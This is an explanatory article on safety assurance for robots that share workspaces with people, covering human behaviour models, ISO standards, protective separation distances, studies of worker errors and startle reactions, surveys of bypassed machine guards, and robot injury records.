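# Assuring robots that share space with people whose movement cannot be predicted

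## Why the person is treated as part of the robot's environment

Assuring a robot's safety means showing with evidence that it will not injure the people around it. Most of these robots are industrial arms and wheeled mobile robots, though humanoids are now joining them, and they work among people who carry parts, clear jams and walk past. Engineers can test a robot, rewrite its program or cap its speed, but they do not have that control over people. Training and floor markings make some movements less likely, but anyone can still step over a line. Safety engineers therefore treat the person roughly as a bridge designer treats wind, as a part of the environment that they cannot control and have to describe by assumptions. The set of behaviours they assume in a safety argument, or the probabilities they assign to those behaviours, is called the *human model*. When a robot hurts someone, an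 error in the human model is one of the first things to check for.

### A death in a storage rack

On 26 January 1979, Robert Williams, a Ford employee in Michigan, went into the third level of a robotic storage area to investigate a malfunction. A transfer vehicle, a machine that moved stock in and out of the racks, struck him from behind and crushed him. The Michigan Court of Appeals gave this account in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987). The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* dates the death a day earlier and says the robot's arm hit Williams in the head while he was fetching a part from a bin. It calls him the first human killed by a robot.

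Williams's estate sued Litton Systems, which had designed and built the storage system. The family claimed that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a noise to warn workers that it was near. A jury awarded $10 million. Litton settled for less, without admitting negligence, and then tried to recover the money from Ford. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989), Litton argued that Ford had agreed to train its employees well and to let nobody into the storage area unless the lock-out system was on. (A lock-out keeps a machine from moving while someone is inside it.) Litton said Ford had then let Williams in untrained, with the lock-out off.

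Litton lost both appeals on the law of indemnity, and neither decision depended on whether its account of the agreement was right. If it was, the system's safety depended on nobody going in while the machine could move. But somebody will want to go in when the machine malfunctions. The Michigan Court of Appeals added in a footnote that an employer's broken promise to train its staff does not relieve a manufacturer of liability for its own negligence.

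A physical barrier also relies on assumptions about how people will behave. In July 1981, Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan, died beside a robot surrounded by a safety barrier. Opening the barrier was supposed to cut the power, but Urada jumped over it and then, apparently by accident, started the robot.

### From fences to shared work

Fences were a good solution for a long time, and for many robots they still are. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, explained that engineers liked fences because they only had to show that the isolation worked, which is usually much easier than showing that the robot's own technology is safe. A robot arm behind a good fence can be fast and strong, and it doesn't need to detect people. But a fence also rules out the jobs in which a person and a robot would be most useful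 to each other, such as one holding a heavy part while the other fastens it.

When a robot works without a fence, the safety argument has to cover the robot's motion, what it carries and what the person may do. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) reorganized its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, around this point. Part 1 covers the robot alone, which ISO classes as partly completed machinery. Part 2 covers the *robot application*, meaning the arm with its gripper, the workpieces, the task program and the supporting machinery. Neither part contains the term "collaborative robot", which the trade uses for light arms sold for work without a fence. ISO's reason is that collaboration is a property of the application and not of the robot alone, so an engineer can validate only an application as collaborative. To use ISO's example payloads, the same light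 arm may be harmless when it moves a box of paper tissues and dangerous when it moves a hot metal bolt.

The replacement vocabulary is based on tasks. The automation supplier IDEC quotes the standard's definition of a *collaborative task* as a portion of the robot's sequence during which the robot application and the operator are in the same safeguarded space, meaning the space that protective measures cover. An application with at least one such task is a collaborative application. The protective measures need not include a fence, and *Warning! Explicit Content* (Nelson Shea, 2025) lists scanners, light curtains and the robot's own safety functions as alternatives. Nelson Shea has chaired the ISO group responsible for this work and has a stake in fenceless cells as an employee of Universal Robots, which makes arms of this kind, but the paper fairly describes what the standard allows.

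ISO's scope already contains a rough model of the people near the robot. They are working adults, and the model leaves out members of the public, such as a child who wanders in from the car park. The workers may misuse the equipment, but only in ways that the integrator, the firm that builds the cell, can reasonably foresee. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use that the designer did not intend but can expect from ordinary human behaviour, such as stepping over a floor marking to pick up a dropped part. When an arm is mounted on a mobile platform, Part 2 does not cover the hazards of the platform's driving.

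### A cell with one open side

In a simple example, a robot arm stands at a table with fences on three sides. The fourth side is open, and a laser scanner near the floor sweeps the approach and measures the distance to anything its beam hits. A worker carries a part in through the open side, sets it on the table and leaves. The arm picks up the part and fits it to an assembly.

When the scanner detects someone approaching, the safety system slows the arm. If the person keeps coming, the system triggers a *protective stop*, an automatic halt to prevent harm. This arrangement, called *speed and separation monitoring*, is meant to bring the robot to rest before a person can reach it. The main alternative, *power and force limiting*, permits contact but keeps its force, pressure or energy below limits set for each part of the body.

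Workers usually do what the job sheet describes, but they also move in other ordinary ways. A worker may step in and bend down for a part that has rolled off the table while the robot's arm is still moving, jog the last few metres because they are late, or lean in from the side with an arm stretched out well above a beam that detects only legs. The cell's designer has to decide which of these movements the safety argument covers.

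### The assurance problem

Write *H* for the set of human behaviours that the argument assumes, and *b* for one behaviour in that set. Write *U* for the set of unsafe states. With speed and separation monitoring, *U* contains every state in which the arm is moving and some part of a person is within its reach. With power and force limiting, it contains every contact above the permitted limits. If *x*(*t*, *b*) is the state of the robot and the person at time *t* when the person behaves as *b*, the designer has to show:

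for every *b* ∈ *H* and every *t* ≥ 0: *x*(*t*, *b*) ∉ *U*

The robot system, which consists of the arm, its controller, the scanner and the brakes, never enters an unsafe state for any human behaviour in the assumed set.

People react to robots, so *b* is better read as a rule that takes what the person has seen so far and gives their next movement than as a path across the floor. A worker who sees the arm halt may take that as an invitation to step in. Eder and colleagues gave the example of a robot with a head and eyes, whose co-workers would expect it to warn them by looking towards a source of danger. A change to the robot can therefore change what people do, even if the assumed set of rules stays the same.

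Enlarging *H* strengthens the guarantee, since a robot that is safe for every behaviour in a large set is also safe for every behaviour in any smaller set inside it. But each added behaviour can only rule out designs, so the fastest acceptable robot for the larger set is at best as fast as the one for the smaller set, and in practice it is usually slower.

Some invented numbers for the example cell show the size of the effect. Suppose the arm comes to rest half a second after the scanner detects a person. If *H* contains only people who walk at up to 1.5 metres per second, a person covers at most 0.75 metres in that time. Adding people who jog at 3 metres per second doubles the distance to 1.5 metres. (ISO's full separation formula has more terms.) The scanner must now trigger the stop when a person is 0.75 metres farther away, and it cannot predict who will start to jog, so the arm halts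 for every colleague who walks past one metre away. The designer can recover some of the lost production by running the arm slowly enough to stop sooner, but the slower speed also reduces production.

The statement becomes useless when *H* is too broad or too narrow. If *H* contains everything a human body can do, including resting a hand on the gripper before the arm starts, then the only robot that is safe under speed and separation monitoring is one that never moves. Every robot passes if *H* is empty, however it moves. Litton's rule was, by Litton's own account, close to the empty case, because it allowed for no behaviour in which a person was inside the racks while the vehicles could move.

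The guarantee also lapses as soon as someone acts outside *H*. If the designer assumed that people would walk and someone runs at the table, the proof is still correct but no longer applies. The arm may well stop in time anyway, because it was moving slowly or the runner started far away, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will. Even a very large *H* can leave out behaviours that matter. For example, the set of all possible paths through the open side at up to 3 metres per second is infinite, but it doesn't include someone climbing over the back fence.

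### Four ways to describe *H*

A *script with errors* lists the steps of the task and the ways a worker may depart from them, such as skipping a step or reaching in too early. Software can then check every listed combination, but *H* does not include mistakes that nobody thought to write down.

A *bound on speed* assumes only that no part of the person's body moves faster than a stated value, whatever the person is trying to do. An engineer can use the bound to compute the *reachable set*, every position the person could occupy within a given time, and keep the moving robot arm out of it.

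A *probability distribution*, typically estimated from recordings of people, gives common movements more weight than rare ones. The requirement changes from never entering *U* to keeping the probability of entering it below a small limit. The calculated probability is reliable only to the extent that people in the cell move like those in the recordings.

An *adversary* is a program that searches, within stated limits, for human behaviour that leads to harm. A single harmful case shows that the design fails under those limits, but finding none does not prove that none exists.

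The choice among these assumptions largely determines whether the factory or the worker bears the consequences of uncertainty. A speed bound covers both the person who drops a part and the person who deliberately lunges at the arm, but the factory loses output whenever anyone is near the robot. A probability distribution can recover much of that output by assuming that people will behave as they usually do, but the worker may be hurt if that assumption is wrong.

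### When the equipment fails

Everything so far assumes that the scanner detects people and the brakes work. But hardware wears out and software has faults, so safety engineers also grade how reliably each safety function works. Under the standard ISO 13849-1, this grade is called the *performance level* and runs from a to e, with e the most reliable. It is based on *PFH_D*, the average probability per hour that a safety function fails dangerously, meaning that it becomes unable to protect someone. A fault that stops the arm unnecessarily does not count.

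Performance level d requires an average probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH_D) of at least 0.0000001 and less than 0.000001. Over 2,000 working hours a year, each function has between a 1 in 5,000 and a 1 in 500 chance of failing dangerously. Such a failure injures someone only if a person is exposed to the hazard before anyone notices the fault.

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required level d for nearly every function. The 2025 edition sets a default for each function, as IBF Solutions explains in *The new standards for industrial robots*. The default is level d for a protective stop and the less demanding level c for an emergency stop, which is triggered by the red button. Designers who depart from a default must carry out and document a fuller risk assessment. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) also introduced a separate class for very weak robots, which usually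 need level b, according to IBF Solutions.

A good performance level is easy to over-interpret, because PFH_D covers equipment failures but not the probability that the human model is wrong. If somebody climbs the back fence of the example cell while the scanner on the open side is working perfectly, no equipment has failed, so PFH_D does not cover the event.

### Controllers that learn

A conventional arm repeats motions that a programmer wrote, and an engineer can inspect them before anyone comes near. A *learned controller*, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from training on data or from trial and error. Nobody wrote its motions down, and a small change in what the camera picks up may produce a motion that no tester has seen. The designer therefore has to bound both what the person may do and what the controller may do in response.

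Eder and colleagues noticed early that robots that learn on the job conflict with established safety practice. The collaborative-robot guidance that ISO was then drafting, most of which is now part of ISO 10218, called for the hardware, software, workplace and task to be final before the hazard analysis. If a robot learns new tasks from a worker's demonstrations on the factory floor, its tasks and software are not final. Checking the demonstration is not enough either. In one experiment they cite, a robot learned to swing up a pendulum by watching a person, but its hand moved quite differently because its grip and hand structure were different, so a safety assessment of the person's motion would not have applied to the robot's. Reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries actions and receives rewards or penalties, is a more immediate problem because the robot has to perform some bad actions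 to learn that they are bad, possibly with the worker standing next to it.

The paper suggests doing part of the checking while the robot is running. A monitor then only has to judge the behaviour that actually happens, rather than the enormous number of behaviours that could. In 2014 this was mostly a list of research questions, as the paper acknowledges.

In the example cell, a neural network could replace the arm's program while the scanner, the speed cap and the protective stop stay the same. If the stop overrides the network and works in time from any motion the speed cap allows, the safety argument can leave out the network, which is why the idea is attractive. This no longer holds if a learned model that finds people in camera images replaces the scanner, because the stop then depends on the model detecting the worker. The model must detect even a worker crouching under the table after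 a dropped part, in a posture that the training images may never have included.

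## Finding out how people move and make mistakes around the robot

A designer can easily forget that someone will crouch under the table, because no job sheet mentions it. The safety argument covers only the behaviour in the human model, so somebody has to find out what people do around the robot. ISO's standards require a hazard analysis, but Chemweno, Pintelon and Decre point out in *Orienting safety assurance with outcomes of hazard analysis and risk assessment* that it is often unclear which steps or methods designers should use for it.

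### Sorting the behaviour

*Considering human/machine interactions*, by Fogliazza, Calegari and colleagues, is a practical starting point. It comes from RECOLL, a project on shared robot cells that the University of York funded through its Assuring Autonomy International Programme, and it sorts what people do in a cell into intended use, accidental access and foreseeable misuse. A safety argument must also cover deliberate bypassing of safeguards and involuntary movement, which are not among RECOLL's groups.

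In the example cell, intended use means carrying a part in, setting it down and leaving. A colleague who backs through the open side while pulling a pallet truck has entered by accident. Stepping in to pick up a dropped part is reasonably foreseeable misuse, and unbolting a fence panel to reach a jam faster is bypassing a safeguard. Jerking an elbow towards the robot arm because it moved suddenly is involuntary movement, which floor markings cannot prevent.

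These are worth keeping apart because a designer finds them in different ways. Designers find misuse mostly by going through the written task and asking how each step could go wrong. HAZOP, a technique from the chemical industry, does this with guide words such as "no", "more" and "other than". *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) applies it to diagrams of what the person and the robot do. One analyst worked through the deviations alone, a trained colleague revised the result, and then robotics and domain experts reviewed the list of hazards. The expert review matters because an analyst who has never worked at the cell won't know that the parts tend to stick.

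To anticipate why workers might bypass a safeguard, the designer asks what they would gain by it. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes a way to rate each incentive as slight or significant, so that a company can start with the machines where the incentives are strongest. One remedy is a mode in which the machine moves only while the worker holds down a control. Accidental entries and flinches are hard to predict by reasoning alone, so someone has to watch people or run experiments.

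### How a slip becomes a forbidden entry

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel classified human errors by what an observer would see rather than what went on in the person's head. *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* (2020) lists his simple forms as repeating an action, reversing the order, omitting an action, acting early, acting late, replacing one action with another, an intruding action, and inserting an action from elsewhere in the task. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) uses only four basic errors: insertion, omission, substitution, and reversal of two neighbouring actions.

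Suppose the job in the example cell has five steps. The worker fetches a part, waits for the arm to finish the previous assembly, steps in, sets the part down and steps out.

- **Omission:** the worker is behind schedule, skips the wait and steps in while the arm is still moving.
- **Reversal:** the worker swaps the wait with the step in, and so waits beside the table, where it will be quicker to set the part down.
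- **Insertion:** after setting the part down, the worker sees a screw on the floor and bends to pick it up just as the arm starts its next cycle.
- **Substitution:** instead of stepping out, the worker stays and holds the part straight because the last one slipped.

Each error leaves a person next to a moving arm. The workers were trying to get the job done and need not have made any decision about robot safety.

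With one error and no actions from outside the job, the five steps give 54 sequences (25 by insertion, 20 by substitution, 5 by omission and 4 by reversal). Many are impossible, such as setting down a part before fetching one. A team can go through the rest by hand, and software can check longer combinations in formal models or simulations. But the 54 sequences don't include "pick up a screw", because it isn't one of the five steps. Somebody has to add it to the list of possible actions before any sequence can include it.

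Timing errors are also hard to describe as a list of actions, because a worker who waits but walks in one second too soon has still done the right steps in the right order. Huck and colleagues therefore describe behaviour with both a sequence of actions and numbers such as walking speed and the position where the worker puts the part.

### Watching a cell

The RECOLL team checked its list against real movements at a station where a worker and a large Fanuc arm loaded metal parts into a fixture for machining and unloaded the finished ones. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *RECOLL Final Report* (2020) describes the method and results.

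1. The team chose *points of interest* to track. On the worker these were the head, elbow and hand, and on the robot the shoulder, elbow and tool end.
2. It wrote an *interaction table*, which gives the regions of the cell where the worker and the robot should be during each sub-task.
3. It recorded the paths people took, using one depth camera for the whole cell and a second for small movements of the head and hands near the fixture.
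4. It set the safety rules. A laser scanner stopped the robot when someone came within 0.5 metres, except in sub-tasks that needed closer work.

The team then compared the table with the recordings. For each run, it calculated the share of time the worker spent outside the intended region, the share in which a tracked point was closer than 0.5 metres, and the share in which both were true.

The first measure was nearly useless on its own, because workers were free to come and go and moved so irregularly that the team couldn't tell a normal run from an abnormal one. The combined measure was much steadier, and four runs stood out. In one, the worker accidentally confirmed an action before it was done, so the robot started too early. In two others, the worker began the next action while the robot was still moving. In the fourth, the worker left the shared space by an unexpected path. These are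 ordinary errors from the previous list: a reversal, two omitted waits and a substitution.

Three of the four unexpected close approaches came from 22 runs of a five-minute job with a single 15-kilogram part. The other came from a longer job with eight small parts, for which the report gives eight runs of 18 minutes but only 126 minutes of recording, enough for seven. Together, the two jobs had about one such approach an hour over just under four hours. This rate is useful, but it comes from a small trial in a prototype cell and shouldn't be applied to other factories.

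Most of the dangerous situations happened during or after a robot error, and most of those errors followed harmless entries that had tripped the conservative safety rules. After a protective stop, the robot may be holding a heavy part over the place where the worker has to stand to restart it. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme took this as an argument for safety zones that adapt to what people do. It at least supports including the restart in the human model, since every unnecessary stop gives someone another reason to walk in.

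RECOLL sets the threshold for a suspicious run from the average of all the runs, so it can miss a mistake that every worker makes. If they all skipped the wait, for example, no run would stand out. The interaction table would still show the mismatch, but only if someone also checked the runs that weren't flagged as suspicious.

### Flinches

People also move without meaning to. In *Expectable Motion Unit*, Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021) tested how a robot's speed and distance affect these movements. They sat 29 people at a tablet and gave them a quiz to occupy their minds roughly as an assembly task would. A small robot arm moved about nearby, then came towards the person and stopped between 0 and 25 centimetres from the edge of the tablet. It approached at 0.25 metres per second in one set of trials and at 0.55 to 1 metre per second in the other. The participants repeated the trials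 after some hands-on training with the robot.

Two coders watched the videos for signs of startle and surprise, including raised eyebrows, rapid blinks and a relieved smile afterwards, as well as shoulder jerks, body twitches and evasive head movements. Because the resulting rates include facial reactions, the share of people who jerked an arm or leaned somewhere dangerous, which a safety engineer would most like to know, must be lower.

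The researchers used the rates to cap the robot's speed at each distance, aiming for a reaction in at most 15% of approaches. For simplicity they made the cap a straight line. The speeds they then used fit *v* = 0.03 + 1.5*d*, with *v* in metres per second and *d* the distance in metres. They tried this out on eleven new people:

| Stopping distance | Speed | Reactions, first coder | Reactions, second coder |
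|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 0.405 m/s | 5% | 0% |
| 20 cm | 0.33 m/s | 5% | 0% |
| 15 cm | 0.255 m/s | 0% | 5% |
| 10 cm | 0.18 m/s | 13% | 13% |
| 5 cm | 0.105 m/s | 19% | 14% |
| 0 cm | 0.03 m/s | 25% | 50% |

Kirschner and colleagues report success in five of the six cases. The second coder's results support that count, but the first coder found 19% at 5 centimetres, which reduces it to four. With so few people, a single reaction changes a rate by about five percentage points, so the difference matters little. The result in the last row is harder to dismiss. When the robot came right up to the tablet, about 4 centimetres from people's fingertips, it startled or surprised many of them even at only 3 centimetres per second.

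The researchers also left the robot's first approach out of the rates behind the speed cap, although people did not expect it and reacted to it far more often than to later ones. Leaving it out makes sense for a worker who knows that the robot keeps coming over, but the rates then don't cover a visitor, or a worker whose robot has stood still all morning and then moves.

A 15% limit also permits 30 reactions in a shift if an arm comes that close 200 times. Slower motion is a sensible way to make flinches rarer, but the protective stop or force limit still has to keep the worker safe when one happens.

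### Zones drawn from where people stood

Recordings of people can also be used directly to design a cell's layout. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) reports on two working cells at two companies. Each used a laser scanner for speed and separation monitoring. The robot slows down when a person enters the warning field and stops when a person enters the protective field inside it.

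Researchers at Fraunhofer IPA, a German institute for manufacturing research, mounted a depth camera over each cell for several shifts. Software estimated the pose of everyone in view, plotted their floor positions as a heat map, and labelled each person as working at the cell or passing by. In both cells the operators spent most of their time in a compact area in front of the fixture and rarely entered large parts of the safety zone.

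The choice of field is a trade-off. A large field lets the robot move fast but catches more passers-by, each of whom stops it. With a small field there are fewer stops, but the robot must move more slowly or brake harder. The method replays the recorded paths against each candidate field *j* and counts the stops it would have caused, which gives a stop rate λ<sub>*j*</sub>. It then picks the field with the lowest value of

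*c*<sub>s</sub>λ<sub>*j*</sub> + *c*<sub>p</sub>(1 − *v*<sub>*j*</sub>/*v*<sub>nom</sub>)

where *c*<sub>s</sub> is the production time lost per stop, *c*<sub>p</sub> is the cost of running slowly, *v*<sub>*j*</sub> is the highest speed the field allows, and *v*<sub>nom</sub> is the robot's normal speed.

The method cut the safety distance in one cell from 1.744 to 1.435 metres, and productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. Bajrami and colleagues call their figures indicative, which seems right for two cells. They found no other companies to test the method, and the two that did were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance tests.

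In this method, a field fitted to past behaviour mostly stays safe when someone does something rare, because every candidate field must first satisfy the separation formula for a person walking in at 1.6 metres per second. The method uses the heat map only to choose among the fields that pass. A safety engineer reviews the proposal, and the camera has no part in stopping the robot, so a tracking error leads to a poor recommendation but does not disable the scanner.

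A smaller field may increase the risk to people who move faster than 1.6 metres per second. Someone who runs in at 3 metres per second covers an extra 1.4 metres for every second the arm takes to stop. If the designer shrank the field by slowing the arm, the arm also stops sooner, so the runner covers less extra distance. But if the old field was bigger than the formula required, trimming it removes a margin that might have protected the runner.

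Dropping the formula and protecting only the places where the camera recorded people would be much worse. Suppose nobody climbs the back fence in 30 recorded shifts. If shifts are independent, the true rate could still be as high as about one shift in ten, at the usual 95% confidence level. A few weeks of video can show where passers-by cause needless stops, but it is weak evidence that nobody will go behind the table.

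### Safeguards that people defeat

Some of the best numbers on bypassing safeguards come from DGUV, the German statutory accident insurance organization, and cover industrial machinery in general. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in 2024, reports a survey of 839 people, most of them workplace safety professionals. On average, they estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of the machines they knew, including 17.2% where this was temporary, for particular tasks, and 10% where it was permanent. Permanent bypassing is especially dangerous for a colleague who doesn't know about it.

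How often people defeat a safeguard depends on its type. Of the respondents, 45.4% said that people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, such as doors with interlocks, compared with 32.1% for fixed guards, such as fences, and 14.9% for devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less. Respondents most often said that people do this while troubleshooting and clearing faults (63.3%), ahead of set-up and repair. Half knew of a case in which a superior was aware that a safeguard had been defeated. So companies often tolerate the practice, and a designer who models it as one worker's secret shortcut will underestimate it.

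These are estimates by people who chose to answer a survey, and the questions were not about robots. Still, the respondents thought that one machine in ten was running with a safeguard permanently defeated, while a safety function at performance level d has at most about a 1 in 500 chance of failing dangerously in a working year. If robot cells are anything like other machines, finding out why people open the guard will often improve safety more than fitting a more reliable switch.

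The practice may be declining. According to DGUV, about 1,000 experts consulted for a 2006 report put the share of affected machines at 37% or more. In the newer survey, 57.3% of respondents thought the practice had become less common over the previous decade. But the two surveys asked different groups, so the drop from 37% to 27.2% does not measure a change over time.

### What injury records contain

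Designers can also look in injury records for behaviour they have missed. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths. The descriptions of 24 mentioned maintenance, and 17 of those specified the kind. In 12 of the 17, the victim was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

South Korean records look similar. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, analysed 369 accidents from 2009 to 2019. Maintenance accounted for 43%. Another 46% happened during operation, but typically in abnormal jobs such as removing debris without properly stopping the robot. The researchers gave unsafe behaviour as the direct cause of 237 accidents, with entering dangerous places among its main forms. That label needs some caution, because a worker who reaches into a running machine may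 have had no convenient way to stop it.

They also examined three real risk assessments that companies had made for robot jobs. The assessments listed 70 hazards in total, most of them mechanical, and none dealt with the operator's personal or psychological traits.

The German survey, the RECOLL recordings and the accident records all point to the moments when normal work has broken down. Robert Williams, too, was looking into a malfunction when he went into the storage rack in 1979. A model of human behaviour that covers only production work therefore leaves out the people who come to fix faults.

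Records are much less useful for estimating how often anything happens. The largest set here is in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), which found 1,076 claims, each with a description of one to three sentences. These descriptions often left unclear two of the first things a safety engineer would ask. The researchers could not determine whether the robot was in a cage in 54.8% of cases, or whether it had power in 32.7%.

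The number of claims fell by 51% over the period, but Suresh and colleagues couldn't calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee counts, and they expect that many injuries never became claims. They coded 75.7% of the claims as "collaborative", but they used the word for applications such as assembly, material handling and welding. The figure is therefore not the share of injuries that involved light arms sold for work without a fence.

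*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 accidents in US reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022, and 23 of them involved mobile robots. Stationary robots mostly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, while mobile robots mostly broke legs and feet. These findings help a designer decide which parts of the body to protect, but they don't measure how likely anyone is to step into a robot's path.

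For that, the designer would need to know how many people stepped in and came out unharmed, which injury records don't show. One accident is enough to show that a behaviour belongs in *H*, but a lack of recorded accidents is very weak evidence that it doesn't, particularly for a new kind of robot that few people have worked beside.

### Getting used to the robot

Many safety engineers worry that people grow careless as a robot becomes familiar, but the evidence is mostly indirect. In the startle experiments, people reacted less after a single approach, which shows that they get used to a robot quickly. This helps if they flinch less, but it is a problem if they also stop watching the arm.

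In 1984, an operator at an American die-casting company died after a robot pinned him against a fixed pole. He had entered the robot's working area without shutting off the power, although he had been trained not to go in while a robot was running. Many at the company considered him among the most adept at working with the plant's robots. CDC's *Occupational Fatality* (1985) noted that the safeguard around the robot was probably less effective against deliberate entry than against unintentional entry, and that neither he nor his colleagues seemed to have recognized the danger of the pole.

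One case can't show that experience raises the risk, and newcomers get hurt too. In Ohio, 114 of the claims came from the temporary-help industry, mostly from people placed in factories. These workers often have less training and don't know the site. The human model should probably include both new workers who don't know where the arm will go next and experienced workers who are sure they do. Recording the same workers in a cell's first week and again six months later would show whether they had begun to stand closer or skip the wait.

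## Setting the distance at which the robot must slow or stop

Once designers know how people approach a cell, they must decide how close people may come before the robot reacts. The *protective separation distance* is the smallest gap at which speed and separation monitoring can still stop the robot in time. It depends on how fast the person moves, how quickly the robot stops, and how far someone can reach past the sensor before it detects them.

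### Adding up the distance

Suppose a worker walks towards the arm in the example cell while the arm swings towards the worker. After the scanner detects the worker, the arm keeps its speed for a reaction time *T*<sub>r</sub> while the electronics process the signal. The brakes then need a stopping time *T*<sub>s</sub> to bring it to rest. ISO/TS 15066, ISO's guidance on collaborative robots, adds up everything that can close the gap in the meantime:

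*S* = *S*<sub>h</sub> + *S*<sub>r</sub> + *S*<sub>s</sub> + *C* + *Z*<sub>d</sub> + *Z*<sub>r</sub>

The first three terms are distances travelled, which Pupa, Arrfou and colleagues (2021), in *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration*, write as integrals of speed over time:

- *S*<sub>h</sub> = ∫ *v*<sub>h</sub> d*t* over the whole of *T*<sub>r</sub> + *T*<sub>s</sub>, where *v*<sub>h</sub> is the person's speed towards the robot. The person keeps walking until the arm is at rest.
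- *S*<sub>r</sub> = ∫ *v*<sub>r</sub> d*t* over *T*<sub>r</sub>, where *v*<sub>r</sub> is the robot's speed towards the person before it brakes.
- *S*<sub>s</sub> = ∫ *v*<sub>s</sub> d*t* over *T*<sub>s</sub>, where *v*<sub>s</sub> is the robot's falling speed during braking.

The *intrusion distance* *C* is how far a part of the body can get past the edge of the sensing field before the sensor reacts. *Z*<sub>d</sub> and *Z*<sub>r</sub> allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot, respectively. The person's position is usually harder to measure. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* gives the robot's error as typically 0.1 millimetres, small enough to ignore, while the person's error comes partly from badly aligned scans and coarse scanner resolution.

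If the person and the arm each keep a constant speed until the brakes engage, most of the integrals become multiplications. An arm that slows at a constant rate averages half its starting speed while stopping, so *S*<sub>s</sub> = *v*<sub>r</sub>*T*<sub>s</sub>/2. The table uses an illustrative reaction time of 0.1 seconds, stopping time of 0.3 seconds and arm speed of 1.0 metre per second.

| Contribution | Calculation | Walking at 1.6 m/s | Running at 3 m/s |
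|---|---|---|---|
| Person's travel, *S*<sub>h</sub> | speed × 0.4 s | 0.64 m | 1.20 m |
| Robot's travel before braking, *S*<sub>r</sub> | 1.0 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Robot's travel while braking, *S*<sub>s</sub> | 1.0 m/s × 0.3 s ÷ 2 | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Intrusion distance, *C* | assumed | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Position uncertainty, *Z*<sub>d</sub> + *Z*<sub>r</sub> | assumed | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
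| **Separation distance, *S*** | | **1.19 m** | **1.75 m** |

The runner needs 0.56 metres more than the walker, because the runner moves 1.4 metres per second faster for 0.4 seconds. If the designer set the scanner for the walker, someone running straight at the arm would reach it before it stopped. With no outstretched hand and no measuring error, contact would come about 0.32 seconds after detection, with the arm still moving at roughly 0.3 metres per second. If reach and measuring error took up the full 0.30 metres allowed for them, contact would come after 0.23 seconds, with the arm moving at nearly 0.6 metres per second.

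Slowing the arm is one way to protect the runner without moving the scanner. If the brakes decelerate the arm at the same rate from any speed, an arm moving at half speed stops in half the time, so the person has less time to approach. At about 0.54 metres per second, the arm would stop in time for the runner at the original 1.19 metres, but it would have to move at this speed, little more than half its original speed, all day in case somebody runs.

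### How far a person reaches past the sensor

The 0.20 metres for *C* is much too small for the example cell, where the scanner sits near the floor. ISO 13855, the standard on where to put safeguards, has quite different rules for low scanners and light curtains. The previous edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), sets *C* at 8(*d* − 14) millimetres for a fine light curtain across the person's path, where *d* is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain can detect. A curtain that detects objects of 39 millimetres reacts soon after a hand passes through, and its *C* is 0.20 metres.

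A low scanner detects a worker's legs, and by then the worker may be leaning forward with an arm stretched out above the beam. To allow for this, the 2010 edition sets *C* at 1,200 − 0.4*H* millimetres, where *H* is the height of the beam in millimetres, with a minimum of 850 millimetres for a standard arm's reach. If the scanner is 200 millimetres above the floor, *C* is 1.12 metres and the total distance for the walker rises from 1.19 to 2.11 metres. Better brakes could not offset this increase, since halving the stopping time would save only about 0.3 metres.

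A sensor that can detect an arm may save more space. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) applies the current rules to a camera or 3D scanner mounted above a robot, with a person walking at 1.6 metres per second and a total response time of 0.3 seconds. If the sensor reliably detects only objects of 200 millimetres or more, the required distance is 1.58 metres. At 70 millimetres, the distance falls only to 1.45 metres, because the sensor could still miss an outstretched arm. At 55 millimetres, the sensor can typically detect the upper arm from the elbow, so the designer has to allow only for a forearm and hand, and the distance falls to 0.973 metres.

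### Where 1.6 and 2.0 metres per second come from

ISO 13855 also gives the human speeds as 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2.0 for arm and hand movements. It describes these values as "time tested and proven in practical experience".

The approach speed the designer assumes depends on the distance. For a light curtain fine enough to detect a hand, the designer first calculates the distance at 2.0 metres per second. If the result is more than half a metre, the designer may recalculate at 1.6, but the distance must stay at half a metre or more. For example, a very fine curtain with *C* = 0 and a total response time of 0.2 seconds needs 0.40 metres. With a response time of 0.3 seconds, the first calculation gives 0.60 metres and the second gives 0.48, which the designer raises to the 0.50 minimum. The lower speed is probably allowed because a person can reach across a short gap but has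 to walk across a long one. Where the sensor detects only legs or a whole body, the designer uses 1.6 at any distance and allows for the arm in *C*.

The 2010 edition of ISO 13855 did not cover running, jumping or falling. Its November 2024 replacement, ISO's *Safety of machinery*, does not cover them either, and notes that other kinds of approach can be faster or slower than its values. It applies to people aged 14 and over. The approach speeds are also unchanged, according to *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a summary by Pilz, which sells safety equipment. A robot cell can therefore comply fully with the current standard and still let the arm hit someone who is running.

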